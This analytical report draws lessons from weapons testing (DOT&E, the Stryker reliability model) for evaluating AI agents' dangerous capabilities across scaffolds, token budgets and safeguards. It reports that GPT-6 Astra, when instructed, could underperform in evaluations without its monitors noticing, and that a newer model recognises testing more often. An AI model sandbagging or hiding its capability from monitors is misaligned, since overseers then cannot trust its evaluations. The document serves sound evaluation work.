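| New, but discoverable earlier | 16 |
| New, and not discoverable earlier | 11 |

Operational conditions were needed to discover only 11 of the 69 problems (16%). Developmental testing had already found most of the others, but the programmes went ahead without fixing them or with fixes that didn't fully work. A high failure rate in operational tests is therefore weak evidence that developmental results are poor predictors of operational performance.

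Among the new problems alone, however, eight of the 18 effectiveness problems could not have been found earlier, compared with three of the nine suitability problems. DOT&E decided which problems counted as discoverable, and it had an interest in showing that its tests were necessary. Still, it makes sense that a test without real users or a simulated enemy would miss more problems with combat performance than with reliability.

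DOT&E also suggested cancelling planned operational tests of three systems, including the F-35 fighter, because the systems had known faults that would have limited what testers could learn. Bad developmental results can therefore be enough to predict failure and save the cost of an operational test. Good developmental results are much weaker evidence that a system will succeed, because they don't reveal problems that only appear in realistic use.

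### Predicting the Stryker's reliability

The Stryker is a family of wheeled armoured vehicles with a common chassis. Dickinson and colleagues combined results from its developmental and operational tests in 2003 to estimate how far each of eight variants could drive between system aborts, which are failures serious enough to take a vehicle out of service. The Army required an average of at least 1,000 miles.

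| | Developmental test | Operational test |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 192,793 | 66,749 |
| System aborts | 131 | 68 |
| Miles per abort | 1,472 | 982 |

The family comfortably met the requirement in the developmental test and narrowly missed it in the operational test, though the 95% interval for the operational figure runs from 774 to 1,264 miles. The figure fell by 33% between the two tests. Dickinson and colleagues say that drops of 20% to 50% are typical of vehicle programmes.

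A different mix of variants doesn't explain the drop. If each variant had failed at the same rate as in the developmental test, the operational test would have had about 46 aborts instead of 68. But the roads, drivers and mission lengths all changed between the two tests, and the operational test lasted only two weeks.

The study's main model describes the distance t that a vehicle of variant j travels before an abort:

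Developmental test: t ~ Weibull(ηⱼ, β)

Operational test: t ~ Weibull(δηⱼ, β)

The Weibull distribution is a standard choice for modeling equipment lifetimes. Here ηⱼ sets the typical distance for variant j, and β determines whether aborts become more or less likely as a vehicle travels further. The multiplier δ is the change from developmental to operational conditions and is the same for every variant. The model is hierarchical, meaning it treats the eight values of ηⱼ as draws from one shared distribution, so the estimate for a variant with few failures can also use data from the others.

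The estimate of δ was 0.83 (95% interval 0.53 to 1.26), which is a 17% drop in reliability from developmental to operational testing. Under the model, the probability of a drop was 83%, so the data don't rule out an improvement.

That drop is only about half the raw one, probably because of β, which was estimated at 0.74. A value below 1 means the risk of an abort is highest early in a run. Runs averaged about 560 miles in the operational test and 1,350 in the developmental test, including those that ended without an abort. The model therefore predicts more aborts per mile in the operational test even if conditions are no harsher.

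The earlier data reduced the uncertainty greatly for some variants and not at all for others. These are the estimated miles between aborts in operational conditions, with 95% intervals:

| Variant | Operational aborts | Operational data only | Both tests combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical evacuation | 0 | At least 657 | 2,529 (751 to 7,245) |
| Commander's vehicle | 1 | 8,494 (1,525 to 335,495) | 2,664 (1,291 to 5,346) |
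| Reconnaissance | 2 | 2,687 (743 to 22,187) | 2,130 (1,038 to 4,185) |
| Engineer squad | 13 | 290 (170 to 545) | 608 (344 to 1,043) |
| Infantry carrier | 35 | 857 (616 to 1,230) | 1,302 (864 to 1,960) |

Combining the two tests improved the estimate for the commander's vehicle the most. The top of its interval was 220 times the bottom with operational data alone, and adding the developmental data reduced that to about four times. The new estimate is also more believable, because the operational estimate of 8,494 miles per abort was mostly luck. No single commander's vehicle drove more than about 2,000 miles in the operational test, and the developmental figure was about 2,200 miles per abort. The medical vehicle had no developmental data and no aborts, so its estimate comes almost entirely from data on the other vehicles.

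For the engineer and infantry vehicles, the combined estimates are much higher than the operational ones, and their intervals are wider in miles. The operational data alone show that the engineer vehicle missed the 1,000-mile requirement. The combined interval just includes 1,000, so an analyst who relied on it could not conclude that the vehicle had failed. Part of the increase in the estimates comes from switching to the Weibull distribution, since the operational-only figures assume a constant failure rate.

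The common multiplier δ may also be partly responsible. It assumes that operational conditions lower every variant's reliability by the same proportion, which makes it another additive rule, but on a logarithmic scale. Miles per abort fell by 46% to 60% for the three variants with more than ten operational aborts. The other four variants with data from both tests improved, but they had only eight operational aborts among them, so chance could account for much of the difference.

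Dickinson and colleagues conclude that combining the tests makes the estimates more accurate and more precise. The narrower intervals support the claim about precision for the variants with few failures. Checking accuracy would require comparing the estimates with a later test or field records, and the study has neither.

Test results on reliability also carry over to other tests more easily than results on success in combat. A National Academies panel that studied the Stryker in 2004 said that analysts can often pool suitability data from different tests fairly easily. If a Stryker fits into a C-130 transport aircraft in training, it will fit during a war. Effectiveness and survivability usually depend on the situation, so earlier results are harder to reuse.

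Even for reliability, analysts rarely pooled data from different test phases. Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman say in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models* that nearly every published analysis of a major weapon used only the last test phase, typically because that phase had the most representative version of the system.

### Cuts at the test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to DOT&E's staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions there. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month and recovered to 45 by January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*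 (2026) puts the starting figure at 126 authorised positions.

The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because of the cuts and partly because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. But staff told GAO they had more programmes to cover, some in areas they didn't know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. An analysis like the Stryker study would be impossible without such data.

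As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons. Its staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. Hegseth has defended the wider change by saying that the department means to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Troops do face a risk when they wait years for a better weapon.

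GAO found a higher risk of weapons reaching troops with undetected faults, but no confirmed case, according to Military Times. Former officials said in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) that the cuts might lower the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety. It is too early to tell, because a fault that testing did not cover may not appear until years after a weapon enters service.

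On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The Defense Department said this was to strengthen operational security, but the files were still on its website in mid-August, according to POGO (2026), a watchdog group that has republished the reports. The 2014 counts of known and new problems come from one of these reports. Without such reports, outsiders can't work out how often developmental results fail to predict operational ones.

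The legal condition for full production still applied in November 2026. The cuts and the missing links changed how closely an independent office can examine the tests and how much the public can learn from them.

### Weapons as a precedent for AI

The Defense Department already applies developmental and operational testing to AI in weapons. Its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems called for realistic tests of both kinds, and for new tests if there was a change in how a system operated, for example through machine learning.

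Much of the approach would also suit AI agents outside the military. Benchmark scores for a model resemble developmental test results, since they come from controlled tasks with clear specifications. In an operational test, the agent's intended users would attempt realistic work with the exact configuration they will have, and people who did not build the agent would run the test. When the contractor and project manager took over the Sergeant York's reliability tests, they were judging a gun they wanted to succeed, and an AI developer that tests its own model before release has a similar conflict of interest.

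The analogy is weaker as a guide to prediction because both Stryker tests used complete vehicles. The drop between them measures the effect of new drivers and conditions on the same system, not how well scores for engines and radios would have predicted the vehicle's performance. The closest AI experiment is running one agent with different users and tasks, rather than joining a model to a new tool.

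The direction of the error also reverses when the concern is a dangerous ability. Weapons tend to do worse in operational tests than in developmental ones, so a buyer who relies on developmental results is too optimistic. The danger with an inability argument is that the full system does better than the earlier results suggested, as GPT-OSS-120B did when testers moved it into Claude Code. Harsh testing is therefore cautious for a weapon, because it makes approval harder, but it makes a model more likely to fail and so look safer than it is.

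Typical soldiers are the right people to test a rifle because they will carry it. A test meant to show that an AI agent cannot complete a harmful task instead needs people as capable as the likely attackers. If one skilled attacker in a thousand could get the agent to complete the task, a test with average users would probably miss it.

Another difference is that an AI agent may never have a final version. The law on weapons has an obvious point at which to apply its condition, between the first small batches and full production, but a developer can replace an agent's model or change its scaffold at any time after release. Weapons change too, and the military retests them in follow-on operational tests. One of the programmes that succeeded in 2014 was a software upgrade to an air-to-air missile already in service. Keeping up with software that changes every week would be much harder.

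Users of AI agents also assemble their own configurations, whereas the Army decides which equipment goes on a Stryker. The Stryker family has ten configurations, but a single AI model can have thousands, and users can write new scaffolds that no tester has seen. The estimate for the medical vehicle shows that a hierarchical model could fill some gaps with data from similar systems. However, the top of that estimate's interval was almost ten times the bottom, even though the vehicles share a chassis.

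Critics say operational testing comes too late. By the time the Sergeant York failed, the Army had already bought some of the guns, and GAO recommended that future programmes settle questions of effectiveness and suitability before even initial production. Testers can do part of this work early. In 2014, operational tests held before the formal initial test found 10 of the 27 new problems. In December 2025, GAO recommended involving testers in planning from the start, testing repeatedly during development, and getting continuous feedback from users. The Defense Department fully agreed with only 7 of the 13 recommendations.

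Late testing is an even greater problem for an AI model that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw a released model as an army can withdraw a faulty vehicle. The developer would have to run an operational test before release, when it knows least about the scaffolds people will build.

There is little evidence that testing itself makes weapons late or expensive, though this is another common complaint. DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2012 cites an assessment for the Pentagon's top acquisition official, which found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned requirements, cost or delay. Tests of AI agents are usually far cheaper than field exercises. They become expensive when they cover many configurations or need skilled people for weeks.

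Operational tests are also small, which limits what testers can learn from them. Four of the eight Stryker variants had two aborts or fewer, and the medical vehicle had none in less than 2,000 miles. Earlier data helped most in these cases. AI testers can often repeat a run hundreds of times, so they have less need to borrow data to estimate one configuration's success rate. But extra runs in one scaffold can't show how the model would do in another.

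## Which configurations developers and government testers evaluate

AI developers describe their tests for dangerous capabilities in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. When a developer concludes that a model lacks an ability, readers need to know which scaffold, tools, token budget and version of the model the testers used, and how many attempts they allowed. Recent cards give only part of this information.

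### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that the model has reached the Critical level for cyberattacks under OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. The table shows what the card's text discloses about five of the tests.

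| Test | Scaffold | Tools and access | Attempts | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine) | Not named | Source code, the fix, debugging tools | 5, combined | Not stated |
| ExploitGym (known flaws in many programs) | Not named | Source code, no internet | Not stated | Yes, size not stated |
| SRE-Bench (analysing compiled programs) | Not named | No source code | 1 and 4 | Not stated |
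| Attacks on a real browser and operating system | Codex with up to 64 subagents | Source code, debuggers, web access | Not stated | Not stated |
| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Not named | No public internet | More than one | Not stated |

The number of attempts per challenge greatly affects results on CyScenarioBench. Astra solved nine of the ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%, so it would have solved about six with one attempt at each. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved six at least once and averaged 27%, so it would have solved about three.

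In the attacks on real software, Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. OpenAI's experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack. These successes show that the ability exists, and the missing token counts hardly affect that conclusion.

The experts could not give Astra any ideas, which suits a threshold about acting without human help. But OpenAI notes that people direct most agent-assisted security research today. If Astra had failed alone, a skilled attacker working with it might still have succeeded.

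OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached the Critical level in biology because it scored below the threshold on all four tests of biological design. This is an inability argument, so missing details matter more here. In one test, Astra had to predict how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble. It had Python, web search and a computer without graphics processors. It scored 0.53, below the threshold of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. A laboratory with graphics processors could run larger specialised models alongside Astra, and the test doesn't show whether that would raise the score to the threshold.

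Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reaches a similar conclusion, with some uncertainty, about the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

Refusals complicate these tests because a model may be able to answer a question it refuses. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, where the threshold was 80%, Astra scored 63% when OpenAI counted refusals as failures and 90% when it counted them as successes. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, excluded refused questions from its scores. Doing the same with OpenAI's results would give about 86%.

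Testers can also use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests. That version isn't always stronger. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, it scored 0.35, while the ordinary Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is sensible when the claim is about the most a model can do.

Further training can produce a stronger version later. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model for security work that the company released to approved customers in November. The model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), while Astra had scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. An estimate that took Astra's score as the limit for this family of models would have been about 6 points too low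 within about two months.

### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

METR mostly tests models in its own scaffolds, even when the developer sells a coding agent. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) examines whether this makes models look weaker. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

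METR's ReAct scaffold is a simple loop of actions and results. Its Triframe scaffold is more elaborate. Before each action, one subagent gives advice, several others propose actions, and further subagents rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated proposal.

METR had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so a researcher ran Opus in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. A bootstrap redraws the results at random many times to show how easily chance could reverse each comparison. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redrawn samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

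On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 solved 16 more of the 45 tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. Claude Code can be much better than one scaffold on one set of tasks and still be no better than another scaffold on other tasks. A tester therefore can't assume that a well-known commercial scaffold is the strongest available, or that a simple one is weak.

Judging from the logs, the commercial scaffolds may have had no advantage because their designers expect a person to check the work regularly, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

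The comparison does not rule out a moderate advantage. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, which might work much better in Codex than GPT-5 does, though the researcher doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. Time horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR estimated 162 minutes for the related GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of these measurements, a METR researcher acknowledges that the intervals are large but says they mostly reflect uncertainty about the tasks. Differences between models on the same tasks are generally significant. Comparing scaffolds on the same tasks should help for the same reason. However, the researcher also concedes that there are too few of the long tasks that matter most for strong agents.

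### The effect of a larger token budget

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much larger effect when it changed only the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task that it completes four times out of five. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best current models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

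About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. No model solved the cyber range The Last Ones until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI's fitted relationship implies that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. If a model fails only the longest tasks, a tester could easily mistake the effect of a small budget for a lack of skill.

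When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million, the time horizon barely changed. AISI did find gains from extra tokens, which were larger for newer models and largest when agents could check their own work. These factors may explain why the results differ. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

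Testers therefore have to find the token budget beyond which performance stops improving for each kind of task. AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. If the score is still rising when the test ends, AISI treats it as a lower bound. In earlier cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. It could not say precisely how much of the performance came from the scaffold rather than the model.

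### What the rules ask for

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the European Union's guidance on testing the most advanced models. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, and companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

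The code calls for elicitation that is at least state of the art. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the relevant appendix, testers must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. They might have to adapt computing budgets, rate limits, fine-tuning, prompts, scaffolds and tools to match likely misusers and the model's expected use.

Testing for misuse and testing for expected use can require different configurations. The expected setting for a coding model might be Codex with its ordinary safeguards and a modest budget. A well-funded attacker might write a new scaffold, use 50 million tokens per attempt and bypass the safeguards. Testing only one of these configurations would miss part of what the code calls for.

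"State of the art" also changes as scaffolds improve, so the same test could meet the standard one year and fall short the next.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to correct for than a small token budget, because giving the model more tokens doesn't help. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found more signs in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra that it recognises when it is being tested. These findings weaken any argument that rests on low scores, though neither shows that the models underperformed in the dangerous-capability tests.

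The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also has to explain what a "significantly more capable" model means for its last risk report. That requirement applies to new models, but a new scaffold can make an existing model more capable. The EU code's requirement to match the expected setting fits that case better.

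In a framework document with clauses keyed to the EU code, METR (2025) calls for trigger points during development and use, some for a light evaluation and others for a full one. METR also calls for safety margins, and an earlier version of the document ties their size to the level of uncertainty.

### Choosing among 240 configurations

Suppose a developer has four models, five scaffolds, four sets of tools and three token budgets. These make 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 240 configurations, too many to test thoroughly.

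Before running any tests, the developer should decide which attackers the claim covers and what resources they have. For example, the claim might be that a criminal group with $10,000 can't use any of the models to complete a particular attack. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt that uses 50 million tokens costs between $400 and $2,000, so the group can afford between 5 and 25 attempts.

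If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the group has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in 5 attempts and a 72% chance in 25. A success rate that looks low for one attempt may therefore be far too high to support the claim. The models to test also depend on the choice of attacker. The developer should include a version without refusals if the group could get around the safeguards, and fine-tuned versions as well if it could obtain the weights.

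A pairwise design can then narrow the field. It needs at least 20 configurations, because there are 20 pairs of model and scaffold and each configuration contains only one of them. Here 20 are also enough. In this table, the letter is the set of tools and the word is the token budget:

| Scaffold | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, low | B, medium | C, high | D, high |
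| 2 | B, high | A, high | D, low | C, medium |
| 3 | C, high | D, high | A, medium | B, low |
| 4 | D, medium | C, low | B, high | A, high |
| 5 | A, medium | B, high | C, low | D, high |

Any two choices appear together at least once. For example, scaffold 3 appears with tool set D in a configuration that uses Model 2, and tool set D appears with the low budget in one that uses scaffold 2.

The developer could also run everything at the high budget and work out the lower-budget scores afterwards by counting runs that had not finished within the lower budget as failures. That leaves 80 combinations to choose from instead of 240. But each run costs more, and the rescored results may be wrong if the agent would have worked differently with a smaller budget.

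Running each of the 20 configurations on ten tasks takes 200 runs. The tasks should be hard enough that some configurations fail but easy enough that others succeed, because testers have no reason to prefer one configuration to another if they all score zero.

Ten tasks are too few to identify the best configuration. If all 20 configurations had a true success rate of 30% and their results were independent, the highest score would still average about 58% by luck alone. The developer should therefore keep several of the top scorers and also compare the averages for each scaffold and tool set, since each scaffold's average comes from 40 runs instead of ten. If scaffold 3 and tool set D both do well on average, the developer should try them together with the strongest model, even though the first 20 configurations combined them only with Model 2.

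The next stage is to improve the leading configurations by reading the logs, fixing faults in how the scaffold connects to the task, and adjusting prompts and reasoning effort. In METR's comparison, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. A tester who looks only at scores would count such answers as failures of the model.

After that, the leading configurations need a test on tasks that nobody used for screening or tuning. Otherwise, their reported scores include lucky screening results and any gains from adjustments that work only on the tuning tasks. On 100 new tasks, a configuration with a true success rate of 30% would usually score between about 21% and 39%, even if it had scored 58% in the screening.

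An inflated score can lead the developer to spend weeks improving a configuration that scored well by luck instead of examining a better one. This risk applies even to an inability argument, where overstating capability errs on the side of caution.

The best configuration tested can be much weaker than the best one possible. Suppose the true success rates of the 240 configurations are normally distributed in logits, centred on 10% with a standard deviation of 1 logit. If the developer picks 20 at random and measures them perfectly, the best of those will typically succeed about 42% of the time, while the best of all 240 will typically succeed about 65% of the time. An attacker could also use a sixth scaffold, which would give configurations outside the 240.

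### How large the margin should be

A safety margin has to cover the configurations that nobody tested, and past scaffold changes give some idea of how large it needs to be. Moving Opus 4.5 from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised its score by about 1.6 logits, and structured tool calling raised GPT-OSS-120B's average in Corral by about 2.4 logits. A margin of 2 logits would have covered only the first change.

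Suppose the developer chooses a margin of 2 logits and wants to claim that no configuration succeeds more than 10% of the time. Subtracting 2 logits from 10% gives 1.5%, so the developer has to show that the strongest tested configuration succeeds less than 1.5% of the time. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 200 failures in a row. With a margin of 2.4 logits, the limit would be 1.0% and it would take about 300 failures.

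Even this could be too little. On the browser tasks in *MedicalHarness*, GPT-OSS-120B failed 216 times in three scaffolds but had a 26% success rate in Claude Code. The margin has to be based on evidence about how much scaffolds differ, and there is least evidence for the tasks that every tested configuration fails.

A margin in time horizons has the same problem. AISI's larger budget raised the horizon about sevenfold, so a developer who tested with 2.5 million tokens and allowed for a doubling would have missed most of the increase. Testing at the largest budget the attacker could afford is better, because the margin then only has to cover what testers can't try.

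### Testing the strongest configuration or the released one

Some people want evaluators to test the configuration that the public will use, as operational testing does for weapons. Safeguards can greatly change what that configuration does. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives approved security teams broader access to its models. When asked to create proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is usable, Astra completed 92% of the tasks under Daybreak Blue and 2.4% without it.

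A test without safeguards would therefore greatly exaggerate what an ordinary user could get from Astra. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes this caution about its own results, because the testers had disabled the cyber safeguards. Restrictions based only on the strongest configuration could also keep useful tools from people who pose little risk.

The released configuration is rarely the only one in use. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply for access to Mythos. Developers also use their models internally before release, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even for internal use of a model as capable as Astra. Attackers may also bypass the public safeguards.

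An inability argument, which claims that a system is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, has to be based on tests of the strongest configuration available to an attacker. If that configuration succeeds at the dangerous task, the argument fails and the developer has to rely on safeguards instead. The released configuration is then the right one to test, preferably with skilled attackers trying to defeat its protections. If developers test only the released configuration, a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that it refused to use it, and a model that refused might still succeed if someone bypassed the safeguards.

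OpenAI's tests of Astra for cyberattacks largely follow this order. The company found the model capable enough to be Critical, then measured how often it refused harmful requests and resisted attempts to bypass its training. Biology is harder because OpenAI's safety case there still relies partly on the model being unable to reach the Critical level. To check that claim, testing the model with a stronger scaffold or better biological tools matters more than testing the public version again.

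### When to test again

A developer can sometimes rely on earlier tests of a similar model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that it is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This is reasonable evidence about general risk, but weaker about any one task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, so a model that is less capable overall may still be the best at a particular dangerous task.

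METR's finding that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk depended on no risk-critical changes to the model's affordances, architecture or training incentives. Affordances are what a system allows the model to do, such as run programs or use the internet. Adding a tool could change them even if the model stayed the same.

Full tests after every update would be impractical. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and on 29 September added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A developer with this schedule needs a quick way to decide which changes need a full test.

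A short, fixed set of harmless tasks could serve this purpose. Suppose the old configuration solves 30% of them and the developer's safety margin is 2 logits. The developer might run a full test after a gain of 1 logit, half the margin, which would raise the score to 54%. If the old and new configurations get different results on 30% of the tasks, 40 tasks give about an 80% chance of detecting this gain.

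Some changes deserve a full test regardless of the short test's result. A tool that lets the agent check its own work deserves one because when *AutoformBench* removed every means of running Lean code, agents that had solved about half the problems solved almost none. A scaffold that fixes the fault that ended most of the earlier runs, such as a malformed tool request, also deserves a full test. A fall in token prices should prompt a new test if it lets the attacker described in the claim afford more tokens or attempts than the developer tested.

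Retesting helps little when a model's weights are public, so its margin has to cover every scaffold, tool and fine-tuned version people will build while the model is in use.
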